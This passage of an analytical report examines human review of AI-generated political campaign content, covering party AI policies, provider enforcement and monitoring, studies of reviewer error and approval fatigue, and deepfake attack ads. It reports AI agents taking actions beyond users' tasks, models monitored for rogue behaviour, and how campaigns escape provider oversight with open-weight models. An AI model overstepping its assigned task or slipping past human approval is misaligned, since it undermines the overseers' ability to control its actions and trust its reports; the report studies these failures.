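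Fleming calls for a thorough review of accuracy and appropriateness but doesn't specify how long the review should take or require a record of it. A campaign manager could therefore approve a press release after ten seconds, and nobody could show that the manager hadn't complied.

The requirement to review "all" AI-generated content is also hard to apply to mass messaging. Few campaigns have the staff to read 40,000 tailored appeals, and a chatbot that answers voters by itself can't meet the requirement. A campaign that adopted this wording would have to give up such tools or count approving a template as reviewing the content. The sample would be more useful if it dealt with templates and chatbots separately, since busy staff will otherwise probably choose the easier interpretation.

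The sample policy and OpenAI's policy can conflict. Fleming permits AI for first drafts of fundraising letters and social media posts, but prohibits content that violates a tool's terms of service. If a campaign drafts a mass fundraising email in ChatGPT and its manager checks every word, the campaign has followed the review procedure but may still have broken its own policy by violating OpenAI's. A campaign therefore needs to read each tool's terms before approving it.

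Another gap is that the sample policy binds campaign staff but not vendors, who should be aware of it "where appropriate" and work in its spirit. In Sheriff Bilal's case, an outside consultant gave the campaign's talking points to ChatGPT. A campaign that wanted the same checks from its consultants would have to put them in the contract, along with a right to see how the consultants carried them out.

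The sample's approach to mistakes is mostly sensible. Staff must report any actual or possible violation immediately, even if they caused it, and the campaign promises to focus on fixing the problem instead of assigning blame. But a violation can lead to dismissal, so a junior staff member who has just sent an unreviewed text to 5,000 voters may not trust that promise. The campaign needs her report quickly to send a correction.

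Media Monitoring Africa, a media watchdog, based its guidelines on those of news organisations. It recommends that parties specify who is responsible for overseeing each AI system. This suits chatbots better than requiring approval of every message, because a named person can be responsible for testing and correcting one without watching it all day. The group also suggests that parties publish their rules, carry out audits and develop shared standards with other parties.

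But parties have different incentives from newspapers, which depend on readers believing what they print. A party may gain votes from a misleading claim if the correction comes after polling day. Media Monitoring Africa leaves each party to decide what happens when it breaks its own principles, so a party that benefited from a breach would also judge it. If a party published its rules, journalists and rival parties could at least compare them with what it does.

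The DNC's policy, at least as reported, covers which AI tools staff may use. They may not use ChatGPT or Claude but may use Google's Gemini for writing code, analysing data and other tasks. An official told Axios that Gemini fits well with the committee's existing software. A short list of approved tools makes it easier to protect data and to know what staff are using. It doesn't by itself improve accuracy, because an unread draft from Gemini can contain the same mistakes as one from ChatGPT.

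A policy for committee staff also doesn't bind every Democratic campaign. Democrats had earlier tried and failed to reach an agreement on AI. According to an article in Florida Politics, DNC spokesperson Hannah Muldavin said the committee would keep discussing the issue with its sister committees. Plans often shift in a busy election year, she said, but that is also when campaigns most need the rules.

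The Biden campaign, by contrast, didn't rely on review alone. It also ruled out using AI to mislead voters, spread deepfakes or deliberately manipulate images, according to Fortune. A staff member who reviewed and approved a deceptive image would therefore have broken the policy, even though she would have met a requirement for review alone.

### What enforcement has looked like

AI companies can act faster than a court because they can cut off a customer's access. OpenAI restricts or ends access when it finds abuse. Anthropic used to reserve the right to act if it learned of a violation, but since November 2026 it can act if it suspects one. It can also respond with a warning or a limit on use, so a suspicion doesn't have to end a customer's access. Still, a campaign that lost its main writing tool over a mistaken suspicion in the last week before an election would have little time to appeal.

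OpenAI used this power in January 2024, when it suspended Delphi, the company that had built a chatbot imitating the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting him. The bot told people it was AI, but OpenAI's rules already banned campaign uses and impersonation without consent. The case shows that OpenAI was prepared to enforce its policy against a domestic political group. The violation was easy to detect because the bot was on a public website and its purpose was obvious.

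More recent examples have mostly involved covert foreign operations. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which helped connect Russia with influence campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it. OpenAI could see these updates because the operatives typed them into ChatGPT. During the US midterms, the company also ran a "war room" to watch for uses that broke its terms and for rogue behaviour by its own models, according to *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026).

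There is less evidence about ordinary campaigns that produce too many messages. OpenAI's description of what it acts against includes election interference, discouraging people from voting and deception about where content came from. It doesn't include honest fundraising emails, although OpenAI's rules ban producing them at scale.

Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) relays a Washington Post finding that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 election cycle. The article presents this as a sign that campaigns are courting voters with AI despite the limits. But a subscription doesn't prove a violation, since a campaign can use ChatGPT for speeches, budgets and internal memos without breaking any rule.

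Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% involved requests that broke the company's election rules. If the second figure applies to the whole sample, it is only about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

The low rate is also weak evidence about campaigns. The analysis covers use of Claude's consumer app, mostly by people with no connection to a campaign. A texting company would more likely connect its own software to the model, and one connection could produce more messages than thousands of individual users. Since Anthropic doesn't require anyone to review campaign messages, the figure also wouldn't count messages that nobody had read.

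Anthropic tests whether Claude follows the company's election rules. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, which included requests to create campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, the rates were 94% and 90%. These tests can show that a model refuses to write election misinformation, but not whether a campaign checked the legitimate material before sending it.

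### What a provider can see

An AI provider can examine the instructions a user types, the text the model returns, and the number and timing of requests. It may also see other software the model operates. It could therefore tell that an account has asked for 400 versions of a fundraising appeal, or that a program requests a new reply every time a voter sends a text.

Almost all the useful work of review happens outside the AI provider's systems. Suppose two press officers ask a chatbot for the same draft. One copies it into a document, spends an hour comparing each claim with its source and deletes half of it. The other pastes it straight into the mass-mailing system. The provider's records could be identical unless the first officer returns to the chatbot for help with her corrections. If a consultant or texting company holds the account, the provider may not even know which campaign the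 text is for.

A provider can sometimes tell that nobody reviewed a message. If an AI agent writes a text and sends it within the same second, no person can have read it first. A longer delay does not show that someone reviewed it, because the message may have waited unread.

This gives OpenAI a practical reason to ban scaled messaging even when people review the messages, although the company doesn't list it among its reasons. If reviewed messages were exempt, any campaign could claim to have reviewed its messages, and OpenAI couldn't check. It can at least look for requests for hundreds of tailored messages, or for a connection between its model and a texting platform.

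Providers could ask for more evidence, for instance by requiring campaigns to approve messages in the provider's own software, which would record who clicked and when. Campaigns have good reason to refuse, because this would also give an AI company a detailed view of their unsent drafts and strategy. The sample policy from Defending Digital Campaigns already requires staff to keep internal polling, opposition research and draft policy statements out of public AI tools. AI companies also have an interest in who wins elections, since the winners will regulate them.

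None of this monitoring works for an open-weight model, which a campaign can download and run on its own computers. The developer may attach conditions to the licence, but it doesn't receive the prompts or drafts and can't switch off a downloaded copy. It would normally learn of a breach only from a voter, a journalist or a former staff member. A campaign that wants to send 40,000 tailored appeals can therefore avoid OpenAI's ban by switching to an open-weight model. Its own rules will then determine whether anyone reads the appeals before they are sent.

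## How often do reviewers catch mistakes?

Nobody appears to have measured how many false claims a campaign's reviewer catches when reading AI-written appeals before they go out. The nearest evidence comes from doctors answering patients, journalists editing scripts, software testers approving commands and students sorting pictures of blood cells. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that experiments on oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, which limits how well their results apply to a real office.

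The detection studies broadly agree that reviewers who work quickly, rarely see a fault and have no easy way to check a claim can miss more than half of the faults, and sometimes nearly all.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did it at least some of the time. But someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say that, and a survey can't measure whether the checks catch mistakes.

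### Checking AI-written text

The experiment closest to campaign work took place in primary care, where doctors increasingly answer patients' messages by editing an AI draft. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 physicians 18 simulated messages with drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged.

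Approving AI replies to voters is a similar job, since the text is short and fluent and more messages are waiting. The physicians probably knew more about medicine than a typical volunteer knows about a candidate's record, so a campaign has no reason to expect better results from volunteers. However, no real patient was at risk, and 20 people and four errors are too few to give a precise rate.

Journalists also let AI mistakes through. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), journalists used AI to help turn articles into short video scripts. An editor found six major errors in the finished videos, four of which came from the AI. In one script, a character offered to "start training my own railings". When asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

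This was a very small test, and many of the errors were stylistic, such as empty dialogue. Nor can a catch rate be calculated from it, because the figures cover only the errors that remained after review. But the journalist's explanation is useful. She noticed an odd phrase and assumed the AI knew something she didn't. A campaign worker could easily do the same with an unfamiliar bill number.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on a larger scale. It used the detector Pangram and found that about 9% of newly published newspaper articles were partly or fully AI-generated. The flagged articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written news to contain invented claims. Any editing those articles received didn't remove the difference. But the comparison doesn't show whether they were edited poorly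 or not at all, and small local papers, which used AI more, may also have fewer editors.

Requiring people to confirm an AI's output doesn't guarantee that they read it carefully either. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built a system that uses AI to draft reviews of research literature and stops at three points until the user confirms the result. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how much they trusted its summaries "without additional human checking". The average was 3.02 out of 5, and 22 people (35%) gave a 4 or 5. Those who expected the system to save more time tended to trust it more, but the correlation was modest (0.30).

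Islam and colleagues conclude that mandatory checkpoints don't by themselves ensure oversight. That is very plausible, since a single click satisfies each checkpoint, but their survey couldn't test it because they recorded attitudes and didn't observe whether anyone checked. Some participants may also have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the required points. Almost 70% wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand, which suggests they didn't want to stop checking.

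### Approving an agent's requests

The largest recent test of human approval comes from software development. Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, so a developer may click "approve" dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

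With a sample that large, chance alone would move the figure by only about two points either way. Other reasons for caution are stronger. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. Anthropic was also promoting an automated check to customers as an alternative. And most people find a computer command harder to read than an email, though these testers were professionals.

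Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests before seeing it may have been approving everything quickly from the start.

Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude's permission requests in ordinary use. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject 39%. They may have changed their minds about what they want, but they seem to give a plan more thought than the next command in a long series. If the same holds in campaigns, a director may do better to focus on a chatbot's fact sheet than on its 300th reply.

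Other studies of agents support the view that approval is weak evidence of what the person thought. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving, rather than growing trust. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's task, and users had personally approved 133 of them. The 148 exclude actions that users blocked, so this doesn't mean they approved 90% of such requests. Most of the rules (114 of 140) postponed the decision by having the agent ask again later.

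In campaigns, these results apply best to volunteers who press "send" on one AI-written text after another, and much less to a communications director who spends an hour on one advertisement with the sources at hand.

### Why rare faults get through

Automation bias is one of two mechanisms that explain much of this. It produces two kinds of error, according to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag. A press officer makes an error of commission if she accepts an invented statistic, and an error of omission if she never checks a fourth doubtful claim in a speech because fact-checking software marked only three.

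Research on aviation, medicine and the military traces this to attention. People with several things to do give less attention to a machine that usually works, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that they skip independent checks most often when their mental workload is high. Effort matters too. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra work. That supports Sterz and colleagues' warning about making reviewers file a report for every rejection.

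The other mechanism is the prevalence effect, in which people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images that imitated airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people learned that there was usually nothing to find and gave up sooner.

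*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among students who classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only a tenth of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, even though they had been told the proportion.

Mistakes in a campaign's texts may be much rarer. If one AI-written text in a thousand contains a false claim, a volunteer who approves 300 texts an hour will see one about every three hours and twenty minutes.

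Unlike a student judging whether a cell is cancerous, a reviewer can look up the answer by comparing a polling address with the county's list. The rare-fault effect should matter less for a reviewer who has to look up every address, because she can't approve the text on a general impression. It probably matters a lot for one who opens the list only when something feels wrong.

Better AI could therefore make reviewers worse at catching mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people a diagram-making tool with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%, and found that people used it less after seeing more errors. The study measured use, not checking, but people are unlikely to become more suspicious of a tool as it makes fewer mistakes.

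A more accurate tool can still be the better choice, even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one system puts 100 false claims into a thousand messages and reviewers catch 70, so 30 get out. A second system puts ten into the same number of messages and its complacent reviewers catch three, so seven get out. The campaign is better off with the second system, but its reviewers contribute very little and don't deserve credit for the result.

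### Does adding a person help?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to reduce performance, presumably because people couldn't tell when to overrule it.

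Human-AI combinations performed worse mainly in decision tasks. They seemed to gain in creative tasks such as writing, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the gain could have been chance. Writing a campaign speech with AI is a creative task, but approving or rejecting a finished text is a decision, so the worse result applies to review. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they did not test today's models.

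*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. The paper interprets this as overreliance, but a milder interpretation is also possible because people did no worse with the AI's wrong answers than without them. Under either interpretation, the help was less reliable when the model was wrong, which is when a reviewer is most needed.

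But reviewers don't always defer to the AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had.

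The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they ignored both quite often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the discriminatory advice still shifted their choices against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion (reluctance to follow a machine) rather than automation bias.

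Frequent disagreement with an AI system is therefore weak evidence of good oversight. A reviewer who rejects a fifth of all drafts may be rejecting good drafts and approving bad ones. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. Campaign staff may feel even more pressure to put the campaign's interests before fairness, because they have usually joined to help the candidate win.

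The result applies better to choosing audiences than to checking facts, because the professionals were judging people and had no source to consult. It also partly conflicts with a University of Washington experiment on hiring. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people in that experiment largely mirrored the bias of simulated AI recommendations. The two experiments had different participants and presented the advice differently, so it would be a mistake to assume that campaign staff will always defer to AI or always resist it.

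### What improves review, and what it costs

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the "cognitive forcing" methods, which reduce overreliance by interrupting people so that they have to think. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the most effective interruptions were often the ones that users found most frustrating.

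Writing her own version of every fundraising email would use up the time that AI saved a reviewer, but she can look up the polling hours before she opens the chatbot's answer, or write down the candidate's position on rent control before she reads the draft. This takes a minute or two for each claim and suits a short list of facts that would do serious harm if they were wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a lighter version on writing. They asked 214 people to review an AI system's plan for a document and the resulting draft, and planted errors in some of the material. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions hidden in the plan. Others had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and added no measurable mental load. Doing both exercises seemed no better and possibly worse.

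Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a campaign that chose its review procedure by asking staff what they found useful could easily choose the wrong one.

Putting the source beside each claim probably gives campaigns the most benefit for the effort. Explanations from an AI system can increase overreliance, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. Checking is easy with a link to the exact roll-call vote, but not with only a fluent paragraph about why the claim is true. Someone still has to open the link, because AI can invent sources, a danger that *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) also raises. Most of the extra work falls on whoever prepares the draft, who has to attach a source to each claim before review.

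General warnings that "AI can make mistakes" take much less effort, but they don't tell a reviewer what to do. The Americans Kelley and colleagues surveyed disliked such warnings and responded better to advice to check the results. A reviewer could also feel sceptical about a text and still approve it without checking because the queue is long. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates scepticism from verification and reliance when it compares what earlier studies measured.

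The evidence on shorter shifts is older and less direct. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Anthropic's figures on long sessions fit that pattern, although different testers saw the dangerous command at different points. None of these studies tested whether a break restores a reviewer's ability to find false claims in AI text. Breaks every half hour would be a sensible precaution, but a campaign would need more volunteers to cover them on a busy evening.

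Adding a second reviewer helps only if the reviewers' judgments are combined in the right way. In Epping and colleagues' data, taking a majority vote among seven students increased misses at 10% prevalence. This happens because, when each person has less than an even chance of spotting a fault, most of a group will usually miss it, and adding people makes that more likely.

A campaign should instead let either reader stop a message. If two readers each miss 51% of faults, and their misses are unrelated, about 26% of faults will get past both. In practice the figure would be higher, because two tired people tend to overlook the same things. Using two readers doubles the reading time and causes more false alarms, since either can wrongly object. The second reader may also be less careful after seeing that the first has approved the message, so it would be better if neither could see the other's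 decision.

The second reader could be another AI system. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether leading models and two commercial review tools could find them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. AI may therefore be good at catching a wrong number in an attack ad but poor at noticing a missing fact, such as the reason an opponent voted against a bill. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a tool that objected to every sentence would also have scored well.

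In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People blocked only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. This supports using software first and saving people for what software does badly. But Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands its check blocked in the test, and a destructive command is easier to define than a misleading sentence.

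Reviewers can also practise on more faults than they would normally see. In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the real work but raised them to 50% of the images that came with feedback. People then missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Campaigns could do something equivalent with seeded errors, which are known faults placed among real drafts and can also be used for audits. It is uncertain how well this would work for text, and someone could send a seeded error to voters.

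All of these measures take time, and even ordinary review can use up much of the time AI saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors, which compared AI-generated replies with what physicians would write. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts often created more editing than they saved because they were too long, left out follow-up questions or included wrong or irrelevant medical details.

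Studies of doctors who used such drafts in practice are a little more favourable. One study of 10,679 replies, included in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found that doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and that they sent longer messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all drafts needed editing and that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

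### Missed faults and missing reviews

All of these experiments measure what a reviewer catches when she is given a draft, but in practice the review may never happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and computer files. User review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request for approval didn't give them enough information to judge it (a few reports involved both). Skipped review was therefore much more common than poorly informed review in these reports, though people who report problems with agents aren't a random sample of users.

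In April 2025, during Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York, the local news site Hell Gate reported that his 29-page housing plan contained garbled passages and a link to a news article with a ChatGPT tag in its web address. Paul Francis, the adviser who wrote the plan, said he had used ChatGPT for research but blamed the garbled text on dictation software.

The tag shows that someone got the link from ChatGPT. It doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the plan, and it misled nobody about housing. The garbled passages were a more serious sign of poor review, because a careful reader should have noticed them whether AI or dictation caused them. It isn't clear who read the final version before the campaign published it, so the plan could be an example of either problem.

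In October, Cuomo's campaign posted an AI-generated video on X called "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani", about his main opponent, and soon deleted it. A spokesperson said that a junior staff member had posted a draft by mistake, before anyone had approved it and without the usual legal review. If so, the campaign had an approval procedure, but a junior staff member could post without going through it.

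That explanation comes from the campaign, and it was convenient because it distanced Cuomo from a video that critics called racist. Blaming a junior employee also resembles the crumple zones that Elish describes. Even if the video was posted by mistake, that doesn't explain why someone chose to give it that content. Better proofreading can't help if the person in charge deliberately approves a falsehood.

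Together with the two Philadelphia cases, these examples give a rough picture of how campaign review fails:

| Case | What is known about review | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Invented news stories on Sheriff Bilal's site | Apparently nobody checked that the articles existed | No fact check |
| Claude's note in Ala Stanford's questionnaire | Nobody proofread the shortened answers | No final check |
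| Cuomo's housing plan | Unclear who read the final version | Unknown |
| Cuomo's video about Mamdani | The campaign said nobody had approved it | No approval, if the campaign is right |

None of the four cases clearly involves a careful reviewer who missed something. But reporters found these cases because the evidence was easy to see, such as a stray note from a chatbot or articles missing from an archive. A plausible but false figure that got past a careful press officer would leave no such evidence, and voters might never learn that AI had supplied it. These cases therefore can't show which kind of failure is more common.

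The two failures need different remedies. More time and better sources would help a reviewer who misses faults, but they would not have stopped a video that no reviewer had approved. To prevent that, the campaign would have needed an account that couldn't post until a second person had agreed.

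## Does human approval stop deliberate deception?

A second approver can keep a bad post off a campaign's account only if she objects to it. Reviewers usually want the campaign to win, and a false claim can win votes, so they may approve a message they know is misleading.

Suppose the state senate candidate asks an assistant to check her ad's claim that her opponent voted eleven times to raise property taxes. He spends an afternoon with the voting records and finds that eight of the eleven votes were procedural. She releases the ad unchanged because she thinks "eleven" makes it stronger. Judged by procedure alone, this is a very good review, because a competent person compared the claim with its source and the candidate knew what he found when she approved the ad.

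Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, and the one a dishonest reviewer lacks is fitting intentions. More time and better sources can't correct this, and may even help the reviewer work out which misleading claims a fact-checker would be slow to catch.

### A video that people chose to publish

On 17 October 2025, during a federal government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign arm for Senate races, posted a 30-second video on X and YouTube. In it, a realistic AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeats "Every day gets better for us" and grins.

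Schumer did say this to Punchbowl News, but Punchbowl had published only the text, according to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025). The committee also left out his surrounding remarks. In a longer extract published by the Daily Caller News Foundation, he calls the shutdown a hard fight and says Democrats are doing better "as the message sinks in". He was describing his party's political position, but in the transcript released by the NRSC, a narrator introduces the line by claiming that Schumer thinks playing with people's livelihoods "is just a game". Newsday (2025) pointed out that the wide grin in the closing shot was also invented.

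The committee labeled the video with a small, transparent "AI GENERATED" watermark in the bottom right corner, and YouTube carried a further notice about altered content. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the watermark wasn't clear enough for people scrolling through their feeds. Joanna Rodriguez, the committee's communications director, replied to critics that "these are Chuck Schumer's own words" and that the video let voters see and hear them. Farid answered that the committee could have put the quotation over a photograph.

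Rodriguez's defence is partly right. The quotation is accurate, and a voter who noticed the watermark would know that the footage wasn't a recording. But the video also shows Schumer gloating as he says the words, and the committee had no evidence that he did. The missing context suggests that he was optimistic for a different reason than the one the video implies.

People can disagree about whether that amounts to deception or just hard campaigning. Either way, another approval step inside the committee would probably have changed nothing, because its staff chose the quotation, added the watermark, announced the video in a press release and defended it when journalists objected.

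A year later such ads were much more common. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September, up from 33 in May. By 11 October the project had found 220, with more than $137 million spent on them, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the latest total.

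The October figures work out at about $620,000 per ad, so it is safe to assume that people approved nearly all of these ads. Many were probably harmless, since the count includes AI used in place of stock footage. But some showed opponents in invented scenes. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas in which his opponent, James Talarico, defaces a Bible with a crayon and delivers a made-up version of Genesis. In Michigan, an ad from the political group Front Line Action showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with a card that read "Death to America". The group told CNN that the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in documented reporting.

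### Editing for persuasion

Human involvement can also make deceptive material more effective. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The study used six English-language articles from covert propaganda campaigns probably linked to Russia or Iran. Each article argued for one main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US-Mexico border wall. Several of the claims were false or debatable.

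For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the original article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style. They generated three articles per topic, or 18 in all. They then surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each person rated four of the six claims without reading about them and the other two after reading an article about each. The ratings made without reading served as the control.

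| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| A GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles after people edited the prompts and discarded weak outputs | Nearly 53% |

The small gap between GPT-3 and the original human-written propaganda was due to two articles that didn't argue for the intended claim, and was no longer statistically significant without them. Human help made a larger difference. Better prompts and selection by people raised agreement by about nine points, above the level for the original propaganda.

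A campaign that did the same would have people directing the system, reading its drafts and rejecting the unpersuasive ones. Its review log could look exemplary, but reviewers who select for persuasion have no reason to reject a persuasive article because it is false.

The experiment is limited evidence about campaigns. It measured readers' opinions straight after they read an article, on subjects most Americans had probably thought little about. A voter who knows that an email comes from a candidate may be more sceptical than someone reading an unfamiliar article. The experiment also didn't test reviewers who were trying to be accurate.

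Newer models need less human help to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) pools three experiments with 16,088 conversations in which models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. *Generative propaganda* analyzed a real propaganda site with ties to Russia and found that it produced more disinformation on a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI, while its articles remained as persuasive as before.

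The nine-point gain from editing is probably out of date, because a campaign no longer needs a skilled editor to get persuasive text. The editor now only has to decide what the text should argue and whether it matters if a claim is false, and a partisan reviewer may get those decisions wrong on purpose.

### Does approval make people more careful?

The main reply to this objection is that review restrains even people with bad intentions, because whoever approves an ad knows what is in it. A campaign manager who signs off on a false ad can't later blame the software. Her signature may expose her to a lawsuit and will embarrass her if a reporter finds out, so she may decide not to sign.

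*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the analysis of the Russian-linked site, provides some support. The researchers interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. In India, these included political consultants, influencers and advertisers who made AI content themselves.

Several of the Indian creators said they feared legal trouble. One influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest, and founders of AI companies said they had turned down "unethical" requests. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media company, began putting a visible watermark on his work. Others worried about their reputations. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm, said his industry was so small that he would lose work if people caught him doing something shady.

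These fears often led creators to make the use of AI obvious. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team made an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph. He thought it delivered its message just as well.

But people have reason to describe themselves as careful, particularly in interviews that may name them. In the same interviews, fear of exposure also led people to hide their campaigns better. One influencer said it was useful to have ChatGPT vary the captions because fact-checkers notice a paid campaign when all the posts look alike. The operators still paid people to post the messages, so a person was behind every post, and the AI helped hide that they were being paid.

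The evidence from Taiwan is weaker. People there can go to prison for spreading deepfakes of candidates, and Daepp and colleagues think this probably deterred local campaigns and influencers. That is a reasonable guess, but they interviewed only people who were fighting disinformation, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials.

Being traceable seems to have restrained the Indian creators, whether or not anyone had formally approved their work. Anonymous troll groups and content farms had much less to lose. This supports requiring a named person to sign off, and making the name easy to find, more than it supports requiring an unnamed staff member to review each message.

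US defamation law complicates the point about liability. Under the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a public official who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If the state senate candidate's opponent sued her, the assistant's note about the procedural votes would be powerful evidence against her. If nobody had checked, the opponent's case would be harder, because failing to investigate doesn't by itself prove recklessness. A campaign can therefore be legally safer if it doesn't check its claims. A rule that required a fact check and a record of it would remove that advantage, so campaigns would presumably resist it.

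How much an ad harms a campaign's reputation depends on what the campaign's own voters will tolerate. Harper said that American campaigns avoided deepfakes in 2024 because staff expected voters to punish them. Republican campaigns and groups were behind 81% of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by October 2026. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to react neutrally or favourably to such ads. When critics attacked the Schumer video, Rodriguez posted that the choice was to "adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose". Having to sign off on an ad is unlikely to restrain someone who is happy to defend it in public.

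### "I approve this message"

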